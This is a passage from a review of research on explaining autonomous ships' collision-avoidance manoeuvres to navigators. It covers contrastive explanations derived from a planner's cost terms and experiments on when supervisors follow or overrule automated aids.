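How well an explanation works depends on the foil, the alternative with which the action is compared. Suppose Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, "the target is on a collision course" explains why own ship turns instead of holding its course, but not why it turns to starboard instead of to port.

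Lipton also argued that a contrast is generally easier to explain than an event on its own. A complete explanation of a turn would cover the traffic, the rules, the ship's handling and every manoeuvre that the planner rejected. To explain why starboard is better than port, the system only has to state how the two turns differ. A short explanation like this should suit a supervisor who has a minute or two to decide. Some of the students in *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* had already asked for such comparisons, either with doing nothing or with other manoeuvres in a ranked list.

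### How the planner scores a track

Jose and colleagues used a planner from *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, by Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro (2016). It tests simple manoeuvres in a fast simulation. The smallest set that Johansen and colleagues recommend has 52 candidates, which combine 13 course changes, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, with four propulsion settings, from normal speed to full reverse. The planner predicts each candidate's track, gives it a penalty score, and starts the manoeuvre with the lowest score. It repeats the process about every five seconds.

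The cost of collision risk depends mainly on distance. In the original formula, a target adds to this cost only if own ship will come within a chosen safe distance of it. With the typical settings, the cost at any moment is proportional to

(1 / t) × (safe distance / predicted distance)⁴ × (relative speed)²,

where t is the time from now until that moment. Halving the predicted distance therefore makes the cost 16 times as high, while an equally close approach twice as far in the future costs half as much. Beyond the safe distance the cost is zero, however wide the margin.

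The planner adds a penalty if a track breaks Rule 14 (head-on encounters) or Rule 15 (crossings). It also penalises tracks that leave the planned course or speed, and changes to the previous command, which keeps the ship from wavering between manoeuvres. The version that Jose and colleagues used has seven costs: one for collision risk, two related to the COLREGs, two for deviating from the planned speed and course, and two for changing the previous speed and course. The total is

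φ(S, τ) = f₁(S, τ) + f₂(S, τ) + … + f₇(S, τ),

where S is the traffic situation, τ is a candidate track, and each f is one of the costs. If T is the set of all candidate tracks, the planner chooses

τ* = arg min φ(S, τ), for τ in T,

which means the track with the lowest total cost.

### From seven costs to one sentence

The explanation compares τ* with the original route and with an alternative of a particular kind, such as a turn to port, a lower speed or a track closer to the original route. The program picks the candidate of that kind with the lowest total cost, so the navigator sees, for example, the best port turn the planner could find rather than an obviously poor one.

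If τ′ is the track for comparison, the program first finds the costs on which the chosen track does better:

F = {f : f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′)}.

It then picks the cost with the largest gain:

f_exp = arg max [f(S, τ′) − f(S, τ*)], for f in F.

The raw value of a cost would mean little to a navigator, so the program replaces it with a familiar quantity: the distance at CPA for collision risk, the rule number for a breach of the COLREGs, and the change of course or speed for a deviation. A template turns the result into a short text.

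One example is the crossing with the target four miles north and four miles east. The table uses three costs instead of seven, and all the values are invented, based on a safe distance of one nautical mile.

| Track | Collision risk | Breach of the COLREGs | Deviation from route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 40 degrees to starboard | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Keep to the original route | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
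| Turn 40 degrees to port | 0 | 20 | 8 | 28 |

The planner chooses the starboard turn, which scores 60 better than the original route on collision risk and 20 better on the COLREGs, but 8 worse on deviation. Collision risk is the largest gain, so the navigator might read: "The starboard turn passes 1.5 nautical miles from the target, compared with 0 on the original route."

This reason would not justify choosing the starboard turn over the port turn, which also passes about 1.5 miles from the target. Here the starboard turn's only advantage is that it complies with the COLREGs, because the port turn takes own ship ahead of the target when it should avoid crossing there. The navigator might then read, "Unlike the port turn, the starboard turn complies with Rule 15." The manoeuvre is the same in both comparisons, but the reason for it changes with the alternative.

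A navigator needs this explanation before the ship starts to turn. The program therefore simulates own ship and the targets in five-second steps, and reruns the planner at each step until the plan first departs from the original route. It then explains that future decision. The simulation assumes that the targets will behave as expected, so the explanation may be out of date if one of them turns before own ship does.

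### What a single reason can hide

These explanations use the same costs that determined the choice of manoeuvre, which is an advantage over having separate software reconstruct a rationale for an opaque model. However, engineers set the weights of those costs to make the ship behave well, and the same weights also determine which reason the navigator reads.

If an engineer raises the penalty for breaking Rule 15 in the example from 20 to 70, the ship still turns to starboard. But the largest gain over the original route is now 70 for following the rule, ahead of 60 for reducing collision risk, so the navigator reads about Rule 15 and not about the impending collision. Johansen and colleagues call the choice of these settings "critically important" and note that tuning them can take a long time. They aimed to produce a sensible manoeuvre, and settings that do so may not rank the reasons as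 a navigator would.

Some costs also have more than one purpose. In the original planner, the cost of deviating from the course is generally higher for a turn to port than for an equal turn to starboard, because the COLREGs favour starboard turns. If that difference decided between the two 40-degree turns, the program would pick course deviation as the reason, and the template would compare one 40-degree change with another without telling the navigator about the rule behind the choice.

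The largest gain may not be enough to justify the manoeuvre. If a track scores 5 better than the alternative on collision risk and 4 better on the COLREGs, but 7 worse on deviation, it wins by 2. Neither gain would have been sufficient alone, yet the navigator sees only the gain on collision risk. The navigator also doesn't see the loss on deviation, which would help in deciding whether the detour is worthwhile.

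A more serious limitation is that the program can nearly always find something in favour of the planner's choice, because a track with a lower total cost than another must be better on at least one of the individual costs. This is true even when the planner has missed a vessel. The undetected fishing boat from the earlier crossing would add nothing to any cost. The navigator would still read, correctly, that the starboard turn passes 1.5 miles from the target, but this would not help them avoid the fishing boat.

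The explanation could expose other errors. If it cited Rule 14 in a crossing, for example, the navigator could tell that the system had mistaken the encounter for a head-on one. But to notice that the system has missed a vessel, the navigator needs to see which targets it has detected, which is the purpose of the input-data layer described earlier. Jose and colleagues therefore put a table of detected vessels on the same screen as the explanations.

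### Four officers and sixteen decisions

The four participants held, or had held, the management-level deck officer certificates required of masters and chief mates. Each session lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers explained what a contrastive explanation is, showed the participants a picture of the display, and asked them to imagine that they were supervising a collision-avoidance system.

In each of four trials, a participant watched a traffic video that started before the planned manoeuvre. A map showed the planned track in white, the alternative in orange and the original route in faint red, with dots marking the predicted positions of the other ships. The explanations appeared at the side, beneath the course and speed for each track. The participant studied the display and wrote down whether to accept or decline the manoeuvre.

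Own ship was an eight-metre boat with a top speed of 34 knots, on a ferry route in calm conditions. There was no risk of running aground, the system had the exact position of every other vessel, and those vessels held a straight course throughout. Two trials had one other vessel, either head-on or crossing. In the third, two vessels approached head-on. In the fourth, own ship had to give way to one crossing vessel while standing on for another, a combination that van de Merwe and colleagues had excluded from their 70 situations.

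All four officers accepted the manoeuvre in both single-vessel trials, and three accepted it in the fourth trial. In the third trial, three declined it. They wanted to contact the other ships and then make a different manoeuvre that broke a COLREGs rule.

An officer can understand that the system rejected a manoeuvre because it breaks a rule, and still prefer that manoeuvre if the other ships agree to it by radio, so those three decisions should not be counted as failures of the explanations. The planner could not make such an agreement, so its reason was sound given its limits but not decisive for the officers. One participant said that seeing the alternative in this trial had made the system's plan easier to accept, so the same comparison may have helped one officer to agree and others to disagree.

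A system that could talk to other ships might remove this reason for taking over. Hodne, Skåden and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, tested a prototype in a ship simulator that answered questions about an autonomous ship's status, decisions and intentions. Its answers were coherent, but people found it less trustworthy to deal with than a human officer, partly because it had no connection to an autonomy system, which led to incorrect answers. People also felt it could not collaborate, and the three officers in the third trial wanted collaboration.

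### What the officers thought of the explanations

After the trials, the officers answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant neutral or uncertain:

- How useful are the explanations for supervising the system?
- How useful are they for understanding its reasoning?
- How useful is it to have an alternative manoeuvre besides the original route?
- Is the information sufficient for making a decision?
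- How do the explanations affect the ability to react quickly?
- How much do you like the explanations overall?

The officers generally found the explanations and the alternative useful. They were less sure that the information was enough to accept or decline a manoeuvre. Jose and colleagues point out that the display lacked things a navigator would expect, such as an electronic chart, radar plotting and a live camera view. The officers' uncertainty may therefore have had little to do with the explanations.

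In their comments, the officers distinguished between simple and complex encounters. One had paid little attention to the explanations in the first trial because "I could look at the trajectory to understand". Another thought that explanations could be useful with several ships and shorten reaction times. This is consistent with the Storfjorden experiment, where navigators supervised well as long as they could infer the system's reasoning from its route. Jose and colleagues suggest that systems could provide explanations only on request, although the officers disagreed about when explanations should appear.

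The researchers picked the kind of alternative for each trial by hand, with advice from a certified officer, but three of the four participating officers would have preferred to choose it themselves. One considered slower speeds unnecessary as alternatives because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Participants also asked for alternatives with different distances at CPA and times to CPA.

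That last request would be difficult to satisfy with the original formula for collision risk. If the safe distance is one mile, tracks that pass 1.2 miles and 2 miles from the target both have a collision cost of zero. The planner would choose between them on other grounds, probably the shorter detour, so the explanation could not mention the passing distance, even though the officer may want to discuss the extra 0.8 miles.

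One officer expected the comparisons to be more valuable on a large ship, which responds slowly and leaves less opportunity to correct a poor choice. This is plausible, but a study with an agile eight-metre boat can't test it. Each of the planner's candidates is also a single change of course and speed, whereas a large ship in confined water may need a sequence of turns. The difference between two sequences is harder to explain in one sentence.

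### Did the explanations increase workload?

Jose and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations can increase cognitive workload, particularly in simple encounters. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but their study provides little evidence for it.

The researchers inferred the increase in workload from the question about reacting quickly, and suggested that the officers had more information to process. They did not use the NASA-TLX or any other measure of workload. Speed and workload often go together, but a navigator may take ten seconds longer to read an explanation and find the decision easier as a result, or decide just as quickly as before but have to concentrate harder.

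The study also did not measure reaction times. The officers could pause and rewind the video freely, although the researchers reminded them that the situation was time-critical. They were therefore estimating how the explanations would affect them under time pressure they had not experienced in the trials. An officer who had paused to read everything might reasonably expect to be slower at sea, but might skip most of the text on a real watch.

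Participants also gave a single rating after all four trials, so it cannot show whether workload rose more in complex encounters than in simple ones. The researchers had to rely on comments for that comparison. The comment about the first trial suggests that the explanation was more redundant than burdensome, since someone who ignores a line of text because the track is self-explanatory spends hardly any effort on it. The comment about several ships suggests that explanations could save time in complex traffic.

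Even if the officers did have to work harder, the comparison may not have been the cause, because the display also had an extra track on the map, a table of courses and speeds, and a table of targets. To separate these possible causes, an experimenter could show the same display with and without the explanations, let the video run without pauses, record decision times, and collect workload ratings after every trial.

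### Novelty and the missing comparison

The positive ratings need similar caution. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that the officers may have rated the display highly partly because it was new to them. This novelty effect tends to fade with time, but each officer used the display for less than an hour. The officers also knew that the researchers questioning them had built the display, which may have made them more generous.

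The study had no comparison group and every trial included explanations, so it can't show, for example, whether the officers would have accepted the same manoeuvres after seeing only the planned track. It also had no agreed correct answers for scoring the 16 decisions. Jose and colleagues asked whether the explanations make officers better at deciding when to accept a manoeuvre, and they recognise that this needs further work.

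*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment from outside shipping, in which 628 people were divided into five groups for a task about recommending exercise. One group had no help from AI, and another saw the AI's choice with one-sided reasons in its favour. The other three saw contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with the choice a person would probably have made, a random alternative, or the participant's own initial answer.

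People who saw the comparison with a likely human choice improved their skill at the task more than people who saw one-sided reasons, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Both groups received explanations, so Buçinca and colleagues could attribute the difference to the comparison itself. People also seemed to learn more from comparisons with a likely human choice than from comparisons with a random alternative, but this difference was only marginally significant.

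The result suggests that a good contrast depends on guessing what the user would have done. This is encouraging for ships, because Jose and colleagues tried to do this by picking alternatives that a seafarer might consider. But learning to recommend exercise is very different from supervising a ship, and an officer with decades of experience may have less to learn from the comparison.

The experiment is also relevant to the officers' wish to choose the alternative themselves. Participants who had to give their own answer first did not learn more or decide more accurately than those whose answer the system predicted, and they felt less competent and less autonomous. A navigator who can request a particular comparison might feel differently from one who must commit to a plan before seeing any explanation. A system could offer a likely alternative first and let the navigator replace it, as one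 of the four officers proposed.

### Importance scores for speed and rudder

Researchers have also shown seafarers explanations that give scores instead of comparisons. The "maritime assistant" in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* gave one score for speed and one for rudder.

Respondents found the output easy to understand, with an average of about 4 out of 5 after the researchers reversed the scale of a negatively worded question. They disagreed more about whether the explanations helped them understand the decision and whether the decision was useful. This is not surprising, because a high score for rudder shows that steering mattered but not the purpose of the turn. In the invented crossing, the starboard and port turns could have identical scores for speed and rudder, even though only one complies with Rule 15.

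The survey cannot show which format is better. It used importance scores drawn to match the correct decision in each picture, not scores from a working planner, and nobody rated the assistant without them. Its eight questions about explanations also turned out to measure three different things, so an overall "explanation quality" score is hard to interpret. A direct test would show navigators the same manoeuvre with importance scores, a one-sided reason or a comparison, and then ask them what would have to change in the traffic for the system to choose differently.

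## Whether transparency improves the decision to follow or overrule

A navigator who understands why a ship is about to turn still has to decide whether to let it turn. Experiments that measured such decisions, mostly with students and other novices, gave mixed results on whether better understanding improves them.

### Four things to measure in one decision

Suppose the system has not detected the fishing boat in the crossing. The system is right to give way to the ship on its starboard side, but its plan is unsafe, so the supervisor should change it.

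A supervisor who knows what the system is going to do, and that it has overlooked the boat, understands the situation. Trust is the belief that the system will keep the ship safe, whereas compliance is letting the system make the turn, whether or not the turn is sound. Correct reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The system is wrong in this case, so correct reliance here means overruling it.

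Supervisors' trust in the system does not always determine whether they follow its plan. A trusting supervisor may overrule the plan after spotting a boat from the window, while a distrustful one may comply because a radio call left no time to plan a better turn. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on it correctly. Someone may trust a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

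A compliance rate alone is a poor measure of how well a supervisor decides when to follow the system. Suppose the system is right in 75 of 100 encounters and the supervisor follows it in 75. If those are the same 75 encounters, every decision is correct. If the supervisor chooses which advice to follow at random, about 63 decisions are correct, compared with 75 if the supervisor always follows the system. In the worst case, the supervisor follows the system in all 25 encounters where it is wrong, and 50 decisions are correct.

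Navigators can also agree with the system without relying on it, for example when they would have turned to starboard anyway. To detect this, most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people make a decision before seeing the advice, then let them revise it. Researchers can then count how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right kept their decision despite wrong advice.

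Research on alarms uses "reliance" more narrowly, to mean carrying on when the alarm is silent, and calls acting when it sounds "compliance". *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated drone task with 68 people, in which compliance was higher and reliance lower with a collision-avoidance aid that tended to miss dangers than with one that tended to give false alarms. On a ship, compliance would be accepting a proposed turn, and reliance would be assuming that all is well because the system has proposed nothing.

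### Why better understanding may not help

A display can raise SA without showing the supervisor the fact they need to decide whether to follow or overrule the system. A supervisor who reads the "GW" label and the planned track could answer SAGAT questions about own ship's role and next course but still not know about the fishing boat. Another might know about the boat but be unable to judge whether the turn will clear it. A third might find the system's reasons so convincing that they stop looking for problems.

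An experiment with a simplified naval display suggests that giving a reason for an aid's advice may change little. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, analysed data from 126 people who had to identify which of six ships was hunting or shadowing their own. An aid highlighted the most likely ship and was right 87 per cent of the time. Half the participants also saw a reason, such as how many of the last 15 moves the ship had spent shadowing them.

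The aid raised accuracy from about 50 to 75 per cent, but giving a reason for its advice made no significant difference to accuracy or compliance. When the aid was wrong, people followed it 74 per cent of the time with the reason and 68 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reason did increase trust, from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

Participants paused for longer when the explanation first appeared, so they did not simply ignore it. More likely, they didn't need it, since those who picked the right ship also identified its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time, with or without the explanation. Patton and colleagues also suggest that tracking all the ships left people little capacity to use it.

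In another experiment, fuller information did improve decisions, but only when the advice was right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes how 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, helped by an aid that recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. The more transparent display showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

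With this display, students accepted correct advice about 91 per cent of the time instead of 86. They also decided faster and rated their workload lower, but they rejected wrong advice no more often (73 per cent, compared with 72). This is discouraging because the errors were visible. If the aid had not accounted for rain, its graph had no rain symbol, much as an undetected boat would have no circle on the ship display.

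If these rates held at sea, then in 1,000 encounters, ten of them with bad plans, the fuller display would prevent about 50 unnecessary takeovers but would not help supervisors catch more of the bad plans. Fewer unnecessary takeovers would be a benefit, but the display would not strengthen a safety case that relies on supervisors to catch the system's errors.

Two studies outside shipping found limited benefits from transparency. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI model's two candidate answers became better at recognising correct suggestions, but did not benefit significantly when the model was wrong. A ranked list of manoeuvres could similarly fail to help navigators when the planner has missed a boat. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident in their decisions, but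 no more accurate than they were with the AI's prediction alone.

### Students who knew what the aid weighed

Pharmer and colleagues studied compliance in two online experiments on ship collision avoidance. In the first, 72 psychology students each steered a ship through 40 short encounters with one other vessel. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The students then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees to either side, or stay on course. They could not change speed. After each encounter they saw a score for safety, efficiency and following the rules.

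Caskade gave each possible turn three penalties, each between 0 and 1, for a small passing distance, a long detour and going against the COLREGs' preference for turning right. It recommended the turn with the lower total. The researchers told the students about these three factors, but not how Caskade combined them. They also said Caskade was reliable but not perfect. It recommended the wrong direction in four of the 32 encounters that required a turn.

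Students followed correct turn advice 72 per cent of the time. They followed advice to turn right more often (82 per cent) than advice to turn left (61 per cent), because they had learned to turn right and pass behind the other ship. In a 2020 study by Wickens and colleagues, participants followed turn advice 66 per cent of the time when a similar aid based it only on safety and efficiency. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the increase to the students knowing that the aid had accounted for the rules when it recommended breaking them.

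That is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it. The 66 and 72 per cent come from different studies, without random assignment between them, so the students may have differed. The scoring had also changed, and the aid now took the rules into account. Students may have followed it more often because its advice fitted the scoring better, regardless of what they knew about how it worked. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a more direct test, in which people who knew about the typical errors of a target-recognition aid trusted it more than people who did not.

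Pharmer and colleagues also give conflicting figures for how often people in the 2020 study followed left-turn advice, with 63 per cent in their introduction and 48 per cent in their results. The new figure of 61 per cent is a large rise if the earlier one was 48, but no rise if it was 63. The lower figure fits the other numbers better, though only the original 2020 paper can settle which is correct. If the 2020 aid recommended left and right turns equally often, 48 per cent and the reported 89 per cent for right turns would average about 69, close to the overall 66, while 63 and 89 would average 76.

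It is equally unclear whether the students became safer. Those who followed correct advice passed the other ship at an average distance of 61 pixels on the screen, compared with 32 for those who rejected it. But Pharmer and colleagues first report that safety improved compared with the 2020 study, then write in their general discussion that it did not.

Students followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in 2020. They followed correct advice only slightly more often, at 72 per cent, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Knowing which factors the aid considered may have made its unusual recommendations more acceptable to students, but it did not show them when the aid was wrong.

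This is to be expected from a briefing, because the screen did not show how the three factors applied to the current encounter.

### A confidence score beside the advice

The second experiment, which first appeared in *When Transparency Fails*, compared two groups directly. Another 56 psychology students did the same task after a similar briefing, and half of them also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. This time the aid made more errors, giving wrong advice in eight of the 32 encounters that required a turn.

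| | With confidence score | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Overall compliance | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| Compliance when turn advice was right | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Compliance when turn advice was wrong | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Compliance with advice to stay on course | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Trust (out of 10) | 7.2 | 8.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the score did not change how far apart the ships passed when the advice was right. In a Bayesian test, the data on overall compliance were about three times as likely if the score had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence that the score made little difference.

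The evidence is weaker for wrong advice, where a difference would matter most. Students with the score followed wrong advice about nine percentage points more often than those without it, but the reported standard errors are compatible with anything from eight points less often to 26 points more often. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the score made students considerably more likely to follow wrong advice.

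The results for wrong advice also contain contradictions. Pharmer and colleagues report in the text that 56.6 per cent of wrong advice was followed across both groups, but their table shows 45.9 per cent for left turns and 53.8 per cent for right turns, and the overall rate cannot be higher than both. In the same table, students who followed the wrong advice passed more than 55 pixels from the other ship, while those who rejected it passed about 21 pixels away. Either the two rows are swapped, or the "wrong" turns were often safer and were classed as wrong because of efficiency or the rules. If they were safer, students who followed them did not make a dangerous mistake.

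Pharmer and colleagues did not measure SA or workload in either experiment, so the score may have improved the students' understanding without affecting their decisions, or it may have affected neither. Navigators also have more to draw on than these students did, such as training, a chart and usually several minutes to decide. They might make better use of a confidence score, or need it less.

### Why the score made no difference

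The confidence scores covered a narrow range, and they did not match how often the aid was right:

| Difficulty | Turn advice that was right | Confidence shown | Compliance, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 9 | 75–80% | 80.6% |
| Moderate | 8 of 11 | 70–74% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 7 of 12 | 65–69% | 64.3% |

The scores ranked the three kinds of encounter correctly, but they understated the aid's accuracy by more than 20 points in easy encounters and overstated it by up to 11 points in hard ones.

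A simple calculation shows why the range matters. Suppose a supervisor has to choose between two turns, judges correctly with probability *h*, and receives advice that is correct with probability *c*. If their errors are independent and the two disagree, the odds that the advice is right are

*c*(1 − *h*) / *h*(1 − *c*),

which favour the advice only when *c* is greater than *h*. A confidence score should therefore change a decision only if it moves from one side of the supervisor's own accuracy to the other. For a student who is right 60 per cent of the time, every score between 65 and 80 is a reason to follow the aid. For one who is right 85 per cent of the time, none of them is.

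The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because Tatasciore and colleagues tested a wider one. About half their students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they had learned meant 60 and 90 per cent. Overall, these students did no better than the others with either display. The confidence ratings changed how willing they were to agree with the aid, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted more of its correct advice (91 per cent, compared with 87) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64 per cent, compared with 74).

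In any case, the aid could have improved the students' choices only slightly. In practice trials without it, they chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time. By the rule above, they should have used their own judgement when the aid was 60 per cent confident and followed it when it was 90 per cent confident. They would then have been right about 86.5 per cent of the time, 3.5 points better than working alone.

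Confidence information is more useful when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. The advice was right 89 per cent of the time when the system's confidence was high, but only 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots who saw the confidence level were less likely to follow wrong advice, and many did the opposite of any low-confidence advice. If a ship's planner were right only a quarter of the time in some kinds of encounter, fixing it would matter more than displaying its confidence.

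The students may also have struggled in the same encounters as the aid. If so, a supervisor who sees a low confidence score is warned not to depend on the system when their own judgement is also poor. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but did not improve their decisions, because people also had trouble with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

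A ship's supervisor might avoid this problem, because humans and sensors often fail in different conditions. A small wooden boat may return a faint radar echo but be easy to see from the bridge on a clear day. If the system showed low confidence in detecting small targets nearby, the supervisor could check by looking out of the window. The students using Caskade had no second source to check against.

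Feedback is another possible explanation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that whether people accept AI advice depends more on the accuracy they have observed than on the AI's stated confidence. Students in both of Pharmer and colleagues' groups saw a score after every encounter, so they could learn how good the aid was. At sea, supervisors rarely get such clear feedback, because even mediocre manoeuvres usually end without a collision. A well-calibrated confidence score could therefore be more useful on a ship than in this experiment.

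Raees and Papangelis likewise list showing an AI's uncertainty among the measures with no effect on correct reliance, although they cite only one experiment for this. Together, these studies give little reason to expect a general confidence score to help a supervisor, but a score for something the supervisor can check might still help.

### Following less when the choice is harder

Students' compliance with the aid fell from 80.6 per cent in easy encounters to 64.3 per cent in hard ones, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more in hard encounters. They attribute the fall to a loss of trust, as the students learned from feedback that the aid made mistakes in hard encounters. They add that the students may have been overconfident in their own judgement.

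The experiment provides little direct evidence for the role of trust. Students rated their trust only once, at the end, so the ratings can't show that trust was lower in hard encounters than in easy ones. Trust also doesn't always follow changes in the automation's reliability. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports an experiment in which it did not, even though people received immediate feedback.

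Compliance could fall in this way even if every student ignored the aid. For example, a student who ignored it and picked the correct turn in 80 per cent of easy encounters, 70 per cent of moderate ones and 60 per cent of hard ones would agree with it 80, 59 and 52 per cent of the time, because the aid makes more errors as difficulty rises. The real students' compliance fell less steeply, so they probably took some notice of the aid, but part of the fall must reflect how often two imperfect judgements happen to coincide.

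When Pharmer and colleagues looked only at correct advice, compliance was about the same in easy and moderate encounters and lower in hard ones. This removes the effect of the aid's errors but not the effect of the students' errors. If the students had chosen a turn before seeing the advice, the researchers could have distinguished those who changed their minds from those who already agreed with it.

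Following the aid less in hard encounters may also have been sensible, because its advice there was hardly better than chance. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that an aid can be worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70 to 75 per cent. The students more clearly missed an opportunity in the easy encounters, where they rejected about a fifth of the advice even though all of it was correct.

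### Trust is a poor substitute for the decision

Students who trusted Caskade more also tended to follow it more. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.59 with the confidence score and 0.67 without. Trust therefore accounted for only 20 to 45 per cent of the variance in compliance. A designer can't reliably predict from navigators' trust in a new display how often they will follow the system, let alone whether they will overrule it when they should.

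Working seafarers have rated their trust in an autonomous ship, but they did not have to decide whether to follow or overrule it. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) had 26 captains, officers and pilots watch a simulated bulk carrier meet a container ship approaching from starboard. A hidden operator steered the carrier, following a script. The carrier avoided the collision every time, but the observers trusted it less when it turned to port, against the COLREGs, than when it turned to starboard. Their trust also dropped when the carrier began to manoeuvre and recovered only partly afterwards.

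Professionals may therefore share the students' reluctance to accept left turns, since they also seem to judge a system by whether it follows the rules. This test is usually sensible, but it fails when a shoal or another ship makes the normal turn dangerous and the system correctly chooses an exception. Song and colleagues' observers could not intervene, so their ratings do not show whether they would have taken over, or whether explaining the port turn would have persuaded them not to.

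## How much to show navigators, and when

Information about a planned manoeuvre is useful only if the navigator sees it in time to act on it. Designers can keep everything on the screen, put some of it in layers that the navigator opens, or show it when the navigator asks or the software calculates that it is needed. Even with the same information, these arrangements make different demands on the navigator's attention.

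### Always visible, opened or requested

A permanent display takes no time to open, and an experienced navigator knows where to look for each item. Searching it is trivial with one target but could be slow in a strait with 20 labelled ones. Still, the display lets a navigator notice a gap they hadn't suspected, such as the missing circle around the fishing boat's echo in the earlier crossing.

This works only if the display shows the echo. Madsen and colleagues put their suggested route on an ECDIS-type chart because navigators know these displays and radar clutter and noise do not affect them. But the fishing boat has no AIS, so a chart that shows only AIS targets would not show it. The radar picture that van de Merwe and colleagues used would still show an unmarked echo.

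Layers keep the opening screen clear, but the navigator has to know that a layer exists, remember how to reach it and have a reason to open it. Reading the new information and then checking the traffic again could take half a minute, a large share of the one or two minutes that navigators had in the Storfjorden experiment.

Requesting an explanation can be quicker when the navigator has a specific question, such as why the system would turn to starboard rather than port. One sentence may be enough, with no change to the rest of the screen. But a navigator who has not noticed a fishing boat will not ask whether the system has detected it. Software that shows information unprompted can alert the navigator to uncertainty it has calculated, such as low confidence in a faint echo, but it cannot warn of a boat it has not detected.

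### Students who could choose how much to see

The most direct evidence on letting people choose whether to see extra detail comes from outside shipping. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments using a version of the uninhabited-vehicle task described earlier, with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. Every student used a basic display, a fuller one that showed how the aid had scored each vehicle, and a setup that let them choose freely between the two.

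In the first experiment, 73 students previewed each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose a display before seeing the advice. They chose the more detailed display for 39 per cent of missions, which they rated 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. They did not reliably choose more detail when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. In the second experiment, 88 students could open the detail at any time with one click, and did so on 43 per cent of missions. Twenty-one never opened it, and 12 opened it every time.

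In both experiments, students were no better at telling good advice from bad when they had a choice than when they used either fixed display. They rated their workload higher with the choice in the first experiment, but not reliably so in the second, which measured workload after every mission. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to look may take effort. In these experiments, the extra detail added little clutter and appeared without delay, so navigators on a busy bridge might be even more reluctant to open it. But experienced officers may be better than students at judging when they need it.

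Opening more detail for harder decisions is sensible, but it doesn't help when an encounter looks easier than it is. If the system hasn't detected the fishing boat, the crossing looks like a simple encounter with one ship. A supervisor who opened the input data in 41 per cent of encounters, regardless of whether the system had missed a vessel, would have it open for about two in five misses. The share would be lower if missed vessels made encounters look easier.

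Giving people information on request looks better when compared with a compulsory briefing on every decision. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who could request information did so on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate.

Some evidence also supports leaving the detail on the screen. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments, students with the fuller fixed display decided faster, reported lower workload and accepted more correct advice, but did not reject more wrong advice. These students had no ships to watch while they read, so the reduction in workload may not carry over to a ship's bridge.

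### Nineteen navigators and a commercial system

In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (2022), Aylward, Weber and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology tested a system that shows some information automatically and some on request. The system, Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), was a product that the marine technology company Wärtsilä had not yet put on sale. AIM automatically draws one suggested manoeuvre on a chart and marks the target it is mainly meant to avoid. The navigator can click on tiles to see alternatives, or use a "play ahead" function to simulate where the ships will be if own ship follows a suggestion.

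The 19 participants were Swedish men. Seven were fourth-year students, and the others included officers, pilots and instructors. They worked in full-mission bridge simulators, usually three at a time, so each met ships that other participants were steering. Everyone completed three scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without, and then joined a group interview. None had a negative attitude to decision support at the start.

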